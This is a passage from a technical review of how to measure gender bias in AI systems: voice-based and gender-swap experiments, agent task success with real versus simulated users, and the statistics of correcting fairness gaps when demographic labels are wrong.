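On that reading, Qwen's interview decision changed with the voice for about a fifth of the requests. The score does not show which gender fared better. Wu and colleagues also report no baseline from rerunning the same requests or comparing two voices of the same gender. Two male voices can differ in pitch, pace and clarity, and a model might answer them differently, so these figures cannot be attributed entirely to gender.

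The researchers also compared the models' recommendations of courses, entertainment and occupations. Their main score for these recommendations is the range of similarity across pairs of groups, which is hard to interpret for gender because women and men form only one pair.

A second experiment used longer conversations, starting with requests that the models had turned down for every voice. The researchers rejected the answer and pressed for the alternative over up to four more turns. Qwen reversed its decision for 71% of the young men's requests and 69% of the young women's, while GLM did so for 91% and 84%. Without the number of requests, it is hard to tell whether GLM's seven-point difference could be chance. Still, the experiment shows why testing only the first reply is not enough, since all these voices had initially received the same answer.

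Both experiments resemble a service conversation more than the writing test does, because the model has to make a decision. But it decides from a few spoken sentences, with no database or policy to consult.

### Open-ended replies to a voice

*VIBE* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) used recordings of human speech instead of synthetic voices. In them, 48 male and 43 female actors say the same 12 neutral sentences with different emotions. The researchers played the recordings to 12 models, most of them small, and gave each model five tasks: suggesting hobbies, writing a story about an imaginary person, profiling a luxury shopper, casting an actor and reviewing a job candidate. Another language model extracted details from the responses, such as the suggested hobby or the character's job. A human checker agreed with 97.2% of 2,280 extracted details.

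The bias score compares how often each answer appears for women's and men's voices. With two groups, it simplifies to

score = 100 × ½ × Σ |P(answer | woman's voice) − P(answer | man's voice)|

where Σ means adding up the differences for all answers. Suppose a model suggests cooking to 50% of women and 20% of men, hiking to 20% of women and 50% of men, and reading to everyone else. The score is ½ × (30 + 30 + 0), or 30. A score of 0 means identical distributions, and 100 means that the two groups never receive the same answer.

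| Task | Average score | Range across models | Models with a significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggest hobbies | 14.02 | 2.45–45.87 | 12 of 12 |
| Write a story | 12.10 | 1.66–37.96 | 12 of 12 |
| Profile a shopper | 10.56 | 3.72–28.79 | 12 of 12 |
| Cast an actor | 6.07 | 0.57–22.23 | 12 of 12 |
| Review a candidate | 1.93 | 0.36–7.09 | 5 of 12 |

Lin and colleagues tested significance by randomly reassigning the gender labels among the actors 10,000 times and recalculating the score each time. All of an actor's recordings shared the same label, which matters because many recordings of one unusual voice are not independent evidence about gender. The test measures how much replies differ between voices for reasons unrelated to gender, which the study with synthetic voices did not measure.

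The model DeSTA had the highest score, 45.87. By the researchers' formula, this means the answers to women and men share about 54% of their distribution, although the researchers describe them as barely overlapping. The difference is still large. DeSTA suggested cooking and yoga more often to women, and hiking and martial arts more often to men. Its stories for women had more nurses, waitresses and librarians as characters, and its stories for men had more mechanics and jazz musicians.

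The test probably exaggerates how much a user's voice affects recommendations in ordinary conversation, because the actors' sentences have nothing to do with hobbies or shopping and leave the model little except the voice to use. A real user who says "I like climbing, what else should I try?" also tells the model about an interest. That could reduce the bias, although the study did not measure this.

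Low bias scores also need careful interpretation. In the candidate reviews, most models gave nearly everyone average competence ratings and average pay. Lin and colleagues warn that a model can score well by ignoring the speaker, including anything relevant the speaker says.

This may also explain why the candidate reviews showed so little bias, while the interview decisions in the study by Wu and colleagues often changed with the voice. When a candidate is borderline and the answer must be yes or no, a slight preference can change the outcome, whereas a written review can describe every candidate as "mid-level". Researchers testing a booking agent should therefore measure the decisions it has to make, such as whether to grant a refund.

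### Ratings of contact-centre workers

Mayilvaghanan and colleagues at the contact-centre software company Observe.AI ran the grading test mentioned earlier with 18 language models on 3,000 real calls. The models answered yes-or-no questions about each call, gave their confidence in each answer, and drafted feedback on the agent's strengths and weaknesses.

The gender swap changed the agent's name and pronouns, and forms of address such as "sir" and "ma'am". The researchers calculated the flip rate for the yes-or-no answers and the mean absolute difference between the 0-to-100 scores.

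The average flip rate for gender was 6.78%. The researchers also sent the same transcript to each model several times to measure random variation, as the previous section recommended. These reruns changed 3.80% of answers on average, but models differed greatly:

| Model | Flips after a gender swap | Flips on a rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.43% | 1.33% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 9.63% | 0.00% |
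| DeepSeek-R1 | 11.76% | 9.00% |
| Average of 18 models | 6.78% | 3.80% |

Random variation could explain most of DeepSeek-R1's flips. Haiku gave the same answer every time it was given the same transcript, so its flips must come from the edits, though not necessarily from the change in gender. One of the paper's example swaps changes "Michael" to "Priya", which also suggests a different ethnicity.

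Other edits changed about as many answers. Changing the formality of the agent's language flipped 7.07%, changing its politeness flipped 6.93%, and swapping names to suggest a different ethnicity flipped 6.02%. Much of the gender figure may therefore reflect sensitivity to any change in the text, as in the rewording tests on medical questions. Swapping one woman's name for another, or one man's name for another, within the same ethnicity would help separate this sensitivity from bias.

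The scores are even weaker evidence of gender bias. A gender swap changed the models' confidence by an average of 4.12 points, compared with 3.38 on a rerun. Scores for positive feedback changed by 2.66 points, less than the 3.22 on a rerun. This contradicts the researchers' statement that their edits had larger effects than random variation on every measure. Scores for suggested improvements changed by 3.52 points after a gender swap.

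For a worker graded on 30 questions, a flip rate of 6.78% means about two answers change, compared with about one on a rerun. Changes that consistently favour one gender would affect average grades, so an employer should also compare the pass rates of the female and male versions.

An unfair grade may influence later ones. When the researchers added notes from earlier coaching to the transcript, the flip rate between different kinds of notes was 16.44%, the highest of any test. A woman who received an unfairly critical note could therefore get worse grades on her next calls even if her name no longer affected the model's grading. Employers could avoid this by withholding earlier feedback from the model.

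Telling the models to be fair helped only somewhat. Across eight models and all types of edit, the change in flip rate ranged from a 4.23-percentage-point drop for Llama 4 Maverick to a 0.26-point rise for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Some grades are also unfair for reasons other than gender. On the original transcripts, the models agreed with human graders on about 82% of answers, so nearly a fifth were wrong by that standard. The grading happens after the call and doesn't affect whether the customer's problem was solved.

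### Task success with real and simulated users

None of these tests measures whether an agent completes bookings, returns or other tasks equally often for women and men. Agent benchmarks such as τ-bench measure task success, but a language model plays the customer. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared these simulated customers with real people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria.

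They chose 18 retail tasks from τ-bench, with three at each of six levels of difficulty. At the hardest level, GPT-4o had failed in all five attempts with a simulated customer, and at the easiest it had succeeded in all five. The success rate with simulated customers therefore averages 50% across the levels by design. Each participant then tried four of the tasks with the same agent. For US participants, the results differed by dialect and age:

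| Age | Standard American English | African American Vernacular English |
|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 49.2% | 41.0% |
| 35–54 | 52.2% | 39.9% |
| 55 and over | 52.1% | 33.4% |
| All | 50.6% | 39.4% |

The difference between dialects remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The simulated average success rate of 50% is almost exactly right for speakers of Standard American English but more than ten points too high for speakers of African American Vernacular English. A developer who relied on simulated customers would see one reasonable success rate and not see that some customers were getting much worse service. The developer could miss a gender difference in the same way.

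Simulated customers can predict the average success rate accurately and still be wrong about particular tasks. Seshadri and colleagues calculated the absolute difference between real and simulated success at each level of difficulty, then averaged these differences, weighted by the number of conversations at each level. The average difference was 11.7 percentage points for Standard American English and 20.3 for African American Vernacular English. Among all US participants, the agent succeeded on 30.8% of the tasks it had always failed with simulated customers, but on only 39.0% of those it had completed three times out of five. These errors run in opposite directions, so they partly cancel out in an overall success rate.

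Simulated customers also ask more questions than real ones and are more polite, which may help an agent that needs more information or hinder one that gets distracted. The agent's success rate also depends on which model plays the customer. On the full set of 115 retail tasks, GPT-4o's success rate as the agent was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. This difference of nearly nine points could easily hide a smaller gap between women and men.

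Instructing a simulated customer to behave like a woman would not solve the problem. Seshadri and colleagues cite research in which giving language models a demographic identity often failed to make them more representative or relied on harmful stereotypes. GPT-4 showed a similar weakness when it wrote unrealistic women-associated requests for Van Koevering and Field. An agent might perform better or worse with such a caricature than with real women.

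A reliable test would have women and men attempt the same tasks in their own words, and would record their self-reported gender. With success rates near 45%, a 95% margin of error of five points requires about 760 conversations per gender. At four conversations per person, that is about 190 women and 190 men, and somewhat more in practice because one person's conversations are not independent. A study of non-binary users would need a similar number of non-binary participants.

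## How wrong gender labels distort a measured gap

Researchers rarely know the self-reported gender of everyone in their data, so they usually calculate parity gaps from labels that are sometimes wrong. Wrong labels can shrink a gap, enlarge it or create one where none exists. The effect depends mainly on whether the label errors are related to the scores.

### Errors unrelated to the score

Suppose a researcher scores how often an agent fails to complete a booking and compares women with everyone else. Because some labels are wrong, each labelled group is a mixture. Let p be the share of women among users labelled female, and q the share of women among the other users. Let m₁ be women's true average score and m₀ everyone else's. If mislabelled users have the same average scores as correctly labelled users from their true group, the averages of the two labelled groups are

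labelled female: p × m₁ + (1 − p) × m₀

not labelled female: q × m₁ + (1 − q) × m₀

Subtracting one from the other gives

measured gap = |p − q| × true gap

With p = 0.9, q = 0.2 and a true gap of 0.30, the measured gap is 0.21. Lamy, Zhong and colleagues (2019), in *Noise-tolerant fair classification*, prove the same result for a broad class of scores. Errors of this kind can hide a gap but cannot create or enlarge one.

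The values of p and q depend on how common a group is as well as on the labeller's accuracy. The table assumes a labeller that is wrong about 10% of the group's members and 10% of everyone else:

| Group's share of users | p | q | Measured gap when the true gap is 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| 10% | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 0.001 | 0.02 |

In the last row, most people labelled as members of the group do not belong to it. A study of non-binary users could therefore miss a large gap even if its labeller is right 90% of the time.

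### False gaps under accuracy parity

The mixture formula does not hold for accuracy parity, because the score |A − v(D)| also depends on the label. A wrong label both puts a dialogue in the wrong group and reverses its score.

Wrong labels can produce a false gap even for a system that always uses a female word for women and never for anyone else. With p still 0.9 and q still 0.2, 10% of the dialogues labelled female are not about women, and the system is marked wrong for correctly using no female word in them. Among the other dialogues, 20% are about women, and the system is marked wrong for correctly using "she". The measured error rates are 0.1 and 0.2, so the false gap is 0.1.

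The same labels can make an imperfect system look better or worse than it is:

| System | Omits a female word for women | Wrongly uses one for others | True gap | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0.10 |
| Errs only on women | 10% | 0% | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Errs only on others | 0% | 10% | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Earlier worked example | 60% | 5% | 0.55 | 0.515 |

If the system's two true error rates are e₁ for women and e₀ for others, the measured gap is

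|(p + q)e₁ − (2 − p − q)e₀ + 1 − p − q|

This equals the true gap when p + q = 1, meaning that both labelled groups contain the same share of misplaced dialogues. Equally mediocre labels for both groups can therefore distort this score less than excellent labels for one group and poor labels for the other.

The consensus label used by Sicilia and Alikhani probably has more errors in the comparison group than in the female group. The female label requires unanimity, so nearly everyone who has it should be a woman (p close to 1), but the comparison group includes women whom some players described neutrally. Mixing in human games raised the estimated rate of wrongly used female words from about 3% to 13%, and some of that rise may therefore be correct descriptions of women.

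### Errors that annotators and systems share

The calculations so far assume that the labeller and the system make mistakes independently. They often won't, because both may rely on the same stereotype.

Suppose a test has 100 photographs of women and 100 of men, and 20 of the women are snowboarding. The annotators and the system all mistake these 20 women for men and are right about everyone else. The system is wrong about 20% of the women and none of the men, so the true gap in error rates is 0.20. But because the annotators labeled the 20 snowboarders as men, the test counts "he" as correct for them. Both measured error rates are therefore zero, and so is the measured gap.

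A developer who used this test to choose the system with the smaller gap would choose the biased system over one that recognised all 100 women. The better system's 20 correct descriptions of the snowboarders would count as errors, so its error rate in the comparison group would be 20/120, giving a gap of 0.17.

Wrong labels have also made the less fair of two types of model look fairer on real data. Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Weak Proxies are Sufficient and Preferable for Fairness with Missing Sensitive Attributes*, found this when they inferred race from surnames to test models that predict reoffending. With the inferred labels, true gaps above 0.10 appeared as gaps of 0.02.

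Labelling errors that are related to the outcome can also exaggerate a gap. Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, imagine a lender that approves everyone from a rich neighbourhood and nobody from a poor one. The rich neighbourhood is home to 70% of one racial group and 30% of another, so the true gap in approvals is 40 points. If a researcher labels all residents with their neighbourhood's majority race, the measured gap is 100 points. The same could happen with writing style. Suppose 70% of women and 30% of men hedge, an agent fails only the hedged requests, and a classifier labels everyone who hedges as a woman and everyone else as a man. The true gap in failures would be 40 points, but the measured gap would be 100.

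A gender classifier's accuracy is a poor guide to how accurately it measures a gap. In *Evaluating Fairness of Machine Learning Models Under Uncertain and Incomplete Information*, Awasthi, Beutel and colleagues (2021) trained seven gender classifiers on census data, with accuracies between 82.7% and 84.5%, and used each to measure the gender gap in how often another model correctly identified high earners. The true gap was 0.115, and the estimates ranged from 0.10 to 0.20. A classifier with 83.8% accuracy produced the worst estimate, while the least accurate classifier came within about 0.005 of the true gap.

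### Dropping unclear cases

Researchers often drop items when annotators disagree or when a tool that infers gender from names has low confidence. The remaining labels are more accurate, but the remaining items are easier for the system. Suppose 80 of 100 photographs of women are clear and 20 are unclear, and a system errs on 5% of the clear ones and 80% of the unclear ones. Its overall error rate for women is 20%. If its error rate for men is 2% on both clear and unclear photographs, the true gap is 18 points, but dropping the unclear photographs reduces the measured gap to 3 points.

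Dropping uncertain cases can also enlarge a measured gap. Chen and colleagues inferred race from location in about 17 million mortgage applications and compared the results with applicants' self-reports. As they required more certainty before assigning a race, the share of applications left unclassified rose from 6.5% to 63%, and they overestimated racial gaps by more.

Pipal and colleagues found a similar problem when they used Claude Haiku 4.5 to infer the race of North Carolina voters from their names. Haiku labelled only about half of them, and it answered "Unknown" disproportionately often for older Black voters. White voters in the sample were on average 4.3 years older than Black voters, and Haiku's labels overstated this difference by 6.0 years. Filling in the missing labels with another tool removed the error from dropping unlabelled voters, but not the error from wrong labels.

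A result that stays the same under a stricter labelling threshold is only weak evidence that the labelling hasn't distorted it. *Entering the Elite, But Remaining Outside Its Core?* (2026) inferred gender from scientists' names and accepted a label only if the tool gave it a probability of at least 0.90. This left 25% of 465,707 scientists unlabelled, and the unlabelled share varied systematically by country and field. Raising the threshold to 0.99 kept the share of women among labelled scientists at about 21%, but that doesn't show that the unlabelled scientists are similar to the labelled ones.

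*What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) argues that readers need a baseline to tell the effect of missing labels apart from an audit's ordinary variation. In a dialogue study, researchers could drop the same number of items at random and compare the resulting gap with the gap measured when labels are missing.

### Correcting the gap

If label errors are unrelated to the system's behaviour, a researcher who knows p and q can reverse the mixture. Dividing the measured gap of 0.21 by 0.7 gives the true gap of 0.30. Accuracy parity needs another step. The researcher first records the share of dialogues with a female word in each labelled group, u₁ and u₀, and then calculates the true shares:

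women: [(1 − q)u₁ − (1 − p)u₀] / (p − q)

others: [p × u₀ − q × u₁] / (p − q)

For the system that is always right, u₁ is 0.9 and u₀ is 0.2. The true shares are then 1 and 0, and the false gap disappears.

A small sample with true labels can be used to estimate p and q. Awasthi and colleagues tested such a correction on professional footballers, inferring nationality from names. With 100 true labels, the correction reduced the average error in the gap from 0.083 to 0.054, while measuring the gap on those 100 players alone gave an error of 0.084. The label errors were nearly independent of the model's predictions. They depended more on the predictions in the census data on gender, where the corrected gap was less accurate than the uncorrected one.

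Zhu and colleagues estimate the error rates without any true labels, by comparing three labellers. They calculate how often each labeller is wrong from the frequencies of the eight patterns that three yes-or-no labels can form. The method requires labellers that do better than chance and make independent errors. Three annotators who all assume that snowboarders are men would not make independent errors. In a test on photographs of faces, with gender labels that were 58% accurate, the method cut the relative error in the gap from 78% to between 9% and 20%. But the researchers had added random noise to the labels and simulated two of the three labellers, so the test favoured their method.

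A random sample with true labels can correct even errors that are related to the outcome. For a simple average, the researcher calculates

corrected average = average prediction − average of (prediction − truth) in the sample

Johansen, Koschnick and Vedel (2026), in *How to deal with machine learning bias in economic history*, used a more general version of this correction to estimate the gender wage gap among 3,271 taxpayers in Stockholm in 1920. Their name classifier mistook about a third of the women for men but rarely mistook men for women. The true gap was 0.822 on a logarithmic scale, but the inferred genders gave 0.713. Correcting the estimate with true labels for 326 randomly chosen people gave 0.814, with a confidence interval 36% narrower than the one from those 326 people alone.

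This correction relies on random selection, which is hard to achieve with voluntary self-reports. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (2026) estimated that 23% of White members and 22% of Black members of a platform in the United States held senior roles. Among members who had reported their race, the figures were 35% and 33%. The gap was similar, but the members who reported their race were evidently not typical. A booking service with the same problem could miss poor treatment of users who decline to state their gender.

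Companies may also be unwilling or legally unable to hold this information. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) describes a proposal for trusted third parties to hold protected data and run the comparison without disclosing individual labels. This would improve access to true labels, but the people who supplied them might still be unrepresentative.

### Using probabilities instead of labels

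Researchers can also weight users by the gender split of their names instead of assigning each name one gender. If 80% of the people with a name are women, each user with that name counts as 0.8 of a woman and 0.2 of a man. Chen and colleagues show that this weighting gives the right gap if women and men with the same name have the same average outcome. This condition holds for a system that receives only the user's name. A system that also receives users' messages might serve women called Alex worse than men called Alex, and weighting would then understate the gap.

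A newer method, BIRDiE, assumes instead that people of the same race who live in the same area have the same average outcome, whatever their name. Pipal and colleagues used it to estimate the difference between Black and White voters in Democratic registration. The actual difference was 52.9 percentage points. Assigning each voter one race understated it by 36% to 65%, and weighting understated it by 58% to 81%. BIRDiE was off by only 1.2 points. But no equivalent method has been validated for gender, and the assumption would fail for a system that reacts to names themselves.

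Correcting for surname changes can make one estimate of a gender gap more accurate and another less accurate. According to *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation* (2026), married surnames led BIRDiE to overstate the gender gap in party preference among Asian voters by 4.2 points. Recovering maiden names reduced this error to 2.8 points but increased the error in the gender gap in turnout among Black voters from 0.3 to 1.0 points.

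### Bounds on the true gap

Without such assumptions, researchers usually cannot determine the gap from names, however many users they study. Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, calculate the full range of gaps that the data allow. If a share w of the people with a given name are women, and an agent succeeds for a share r of everyone with that name, then the share who are women and for whom the agent succeeds lies between max(0, w + r − 1) and min(w, r).

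Suppose an agent succeeds for 80 of 100 users with mostly female names and 90 of 100 users with mostly male names. The names suggest a gap of 10 points in men's favour, but the true gap could lie anywhere in these ranges:

| Share of each name group with its more common gender | Possible true gap |
|---|---|
| 80% | 30 points in men's favour to 30 in women's favour |
| 95% | 0 to 20 points in men's favour |
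| 99% | 8 to 12 points in men's favour |

The ranges are wide because a few men with female names could account for many of the failures or for none. They depend only on the assumption that the records used to estimate w describe the agent's users, and do not include sampling error. Kallus and colleagues found wide ranges for racial gaps in lending when they inferred race from location and income, but narrow ranges in a study of drug doses, where genetic data predicted race well.

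Some researchers narrow the range with further assumptions. *Beyond Internal Data* (2025), which studies outcomes and group labels from separate datasets, excludes scenarios where the disadvantaged group's success rate is more than five times the other group's. Researchers should state such an exclusion beside the result, because the narrower range depends on it.

### Which errors counterfactual swaps avoid

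With a counterfactual swap, researchers don't have to guess a real user's gender because they choose the cue. When they change "my mom" to "my dad" in a request, they know which pronoun is correct in each reply. Both versions have the same setting and task, so a stereotype about snowboarders cannot cause either one to be mislabeled.

Names are less certain cues to gender. Andrea is usually a woman's name in English and a man's name in Italian, so a model may not associate it with the gender the researcher intended. If too many names are ambiguous, the test will understate the model's response to gender, much as the mixture formula predicts. Researchers can check the names by asking people from the relevant country what gender each one suggests, or avoid the problem by using explicit words such as "my mother".

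Automatic rewriting can reintroduce errors shared by a request and its reference answer. If a rewriting model leaves "her" in both a request about a father and the reference answer, a system that repeats "her" will score well. Swapping gendered words in the text also leaves a photograph unchanged, so researchers still need a reliable gender label for the person pictured. They also still need to know which users are women to measure how well the system works for them.
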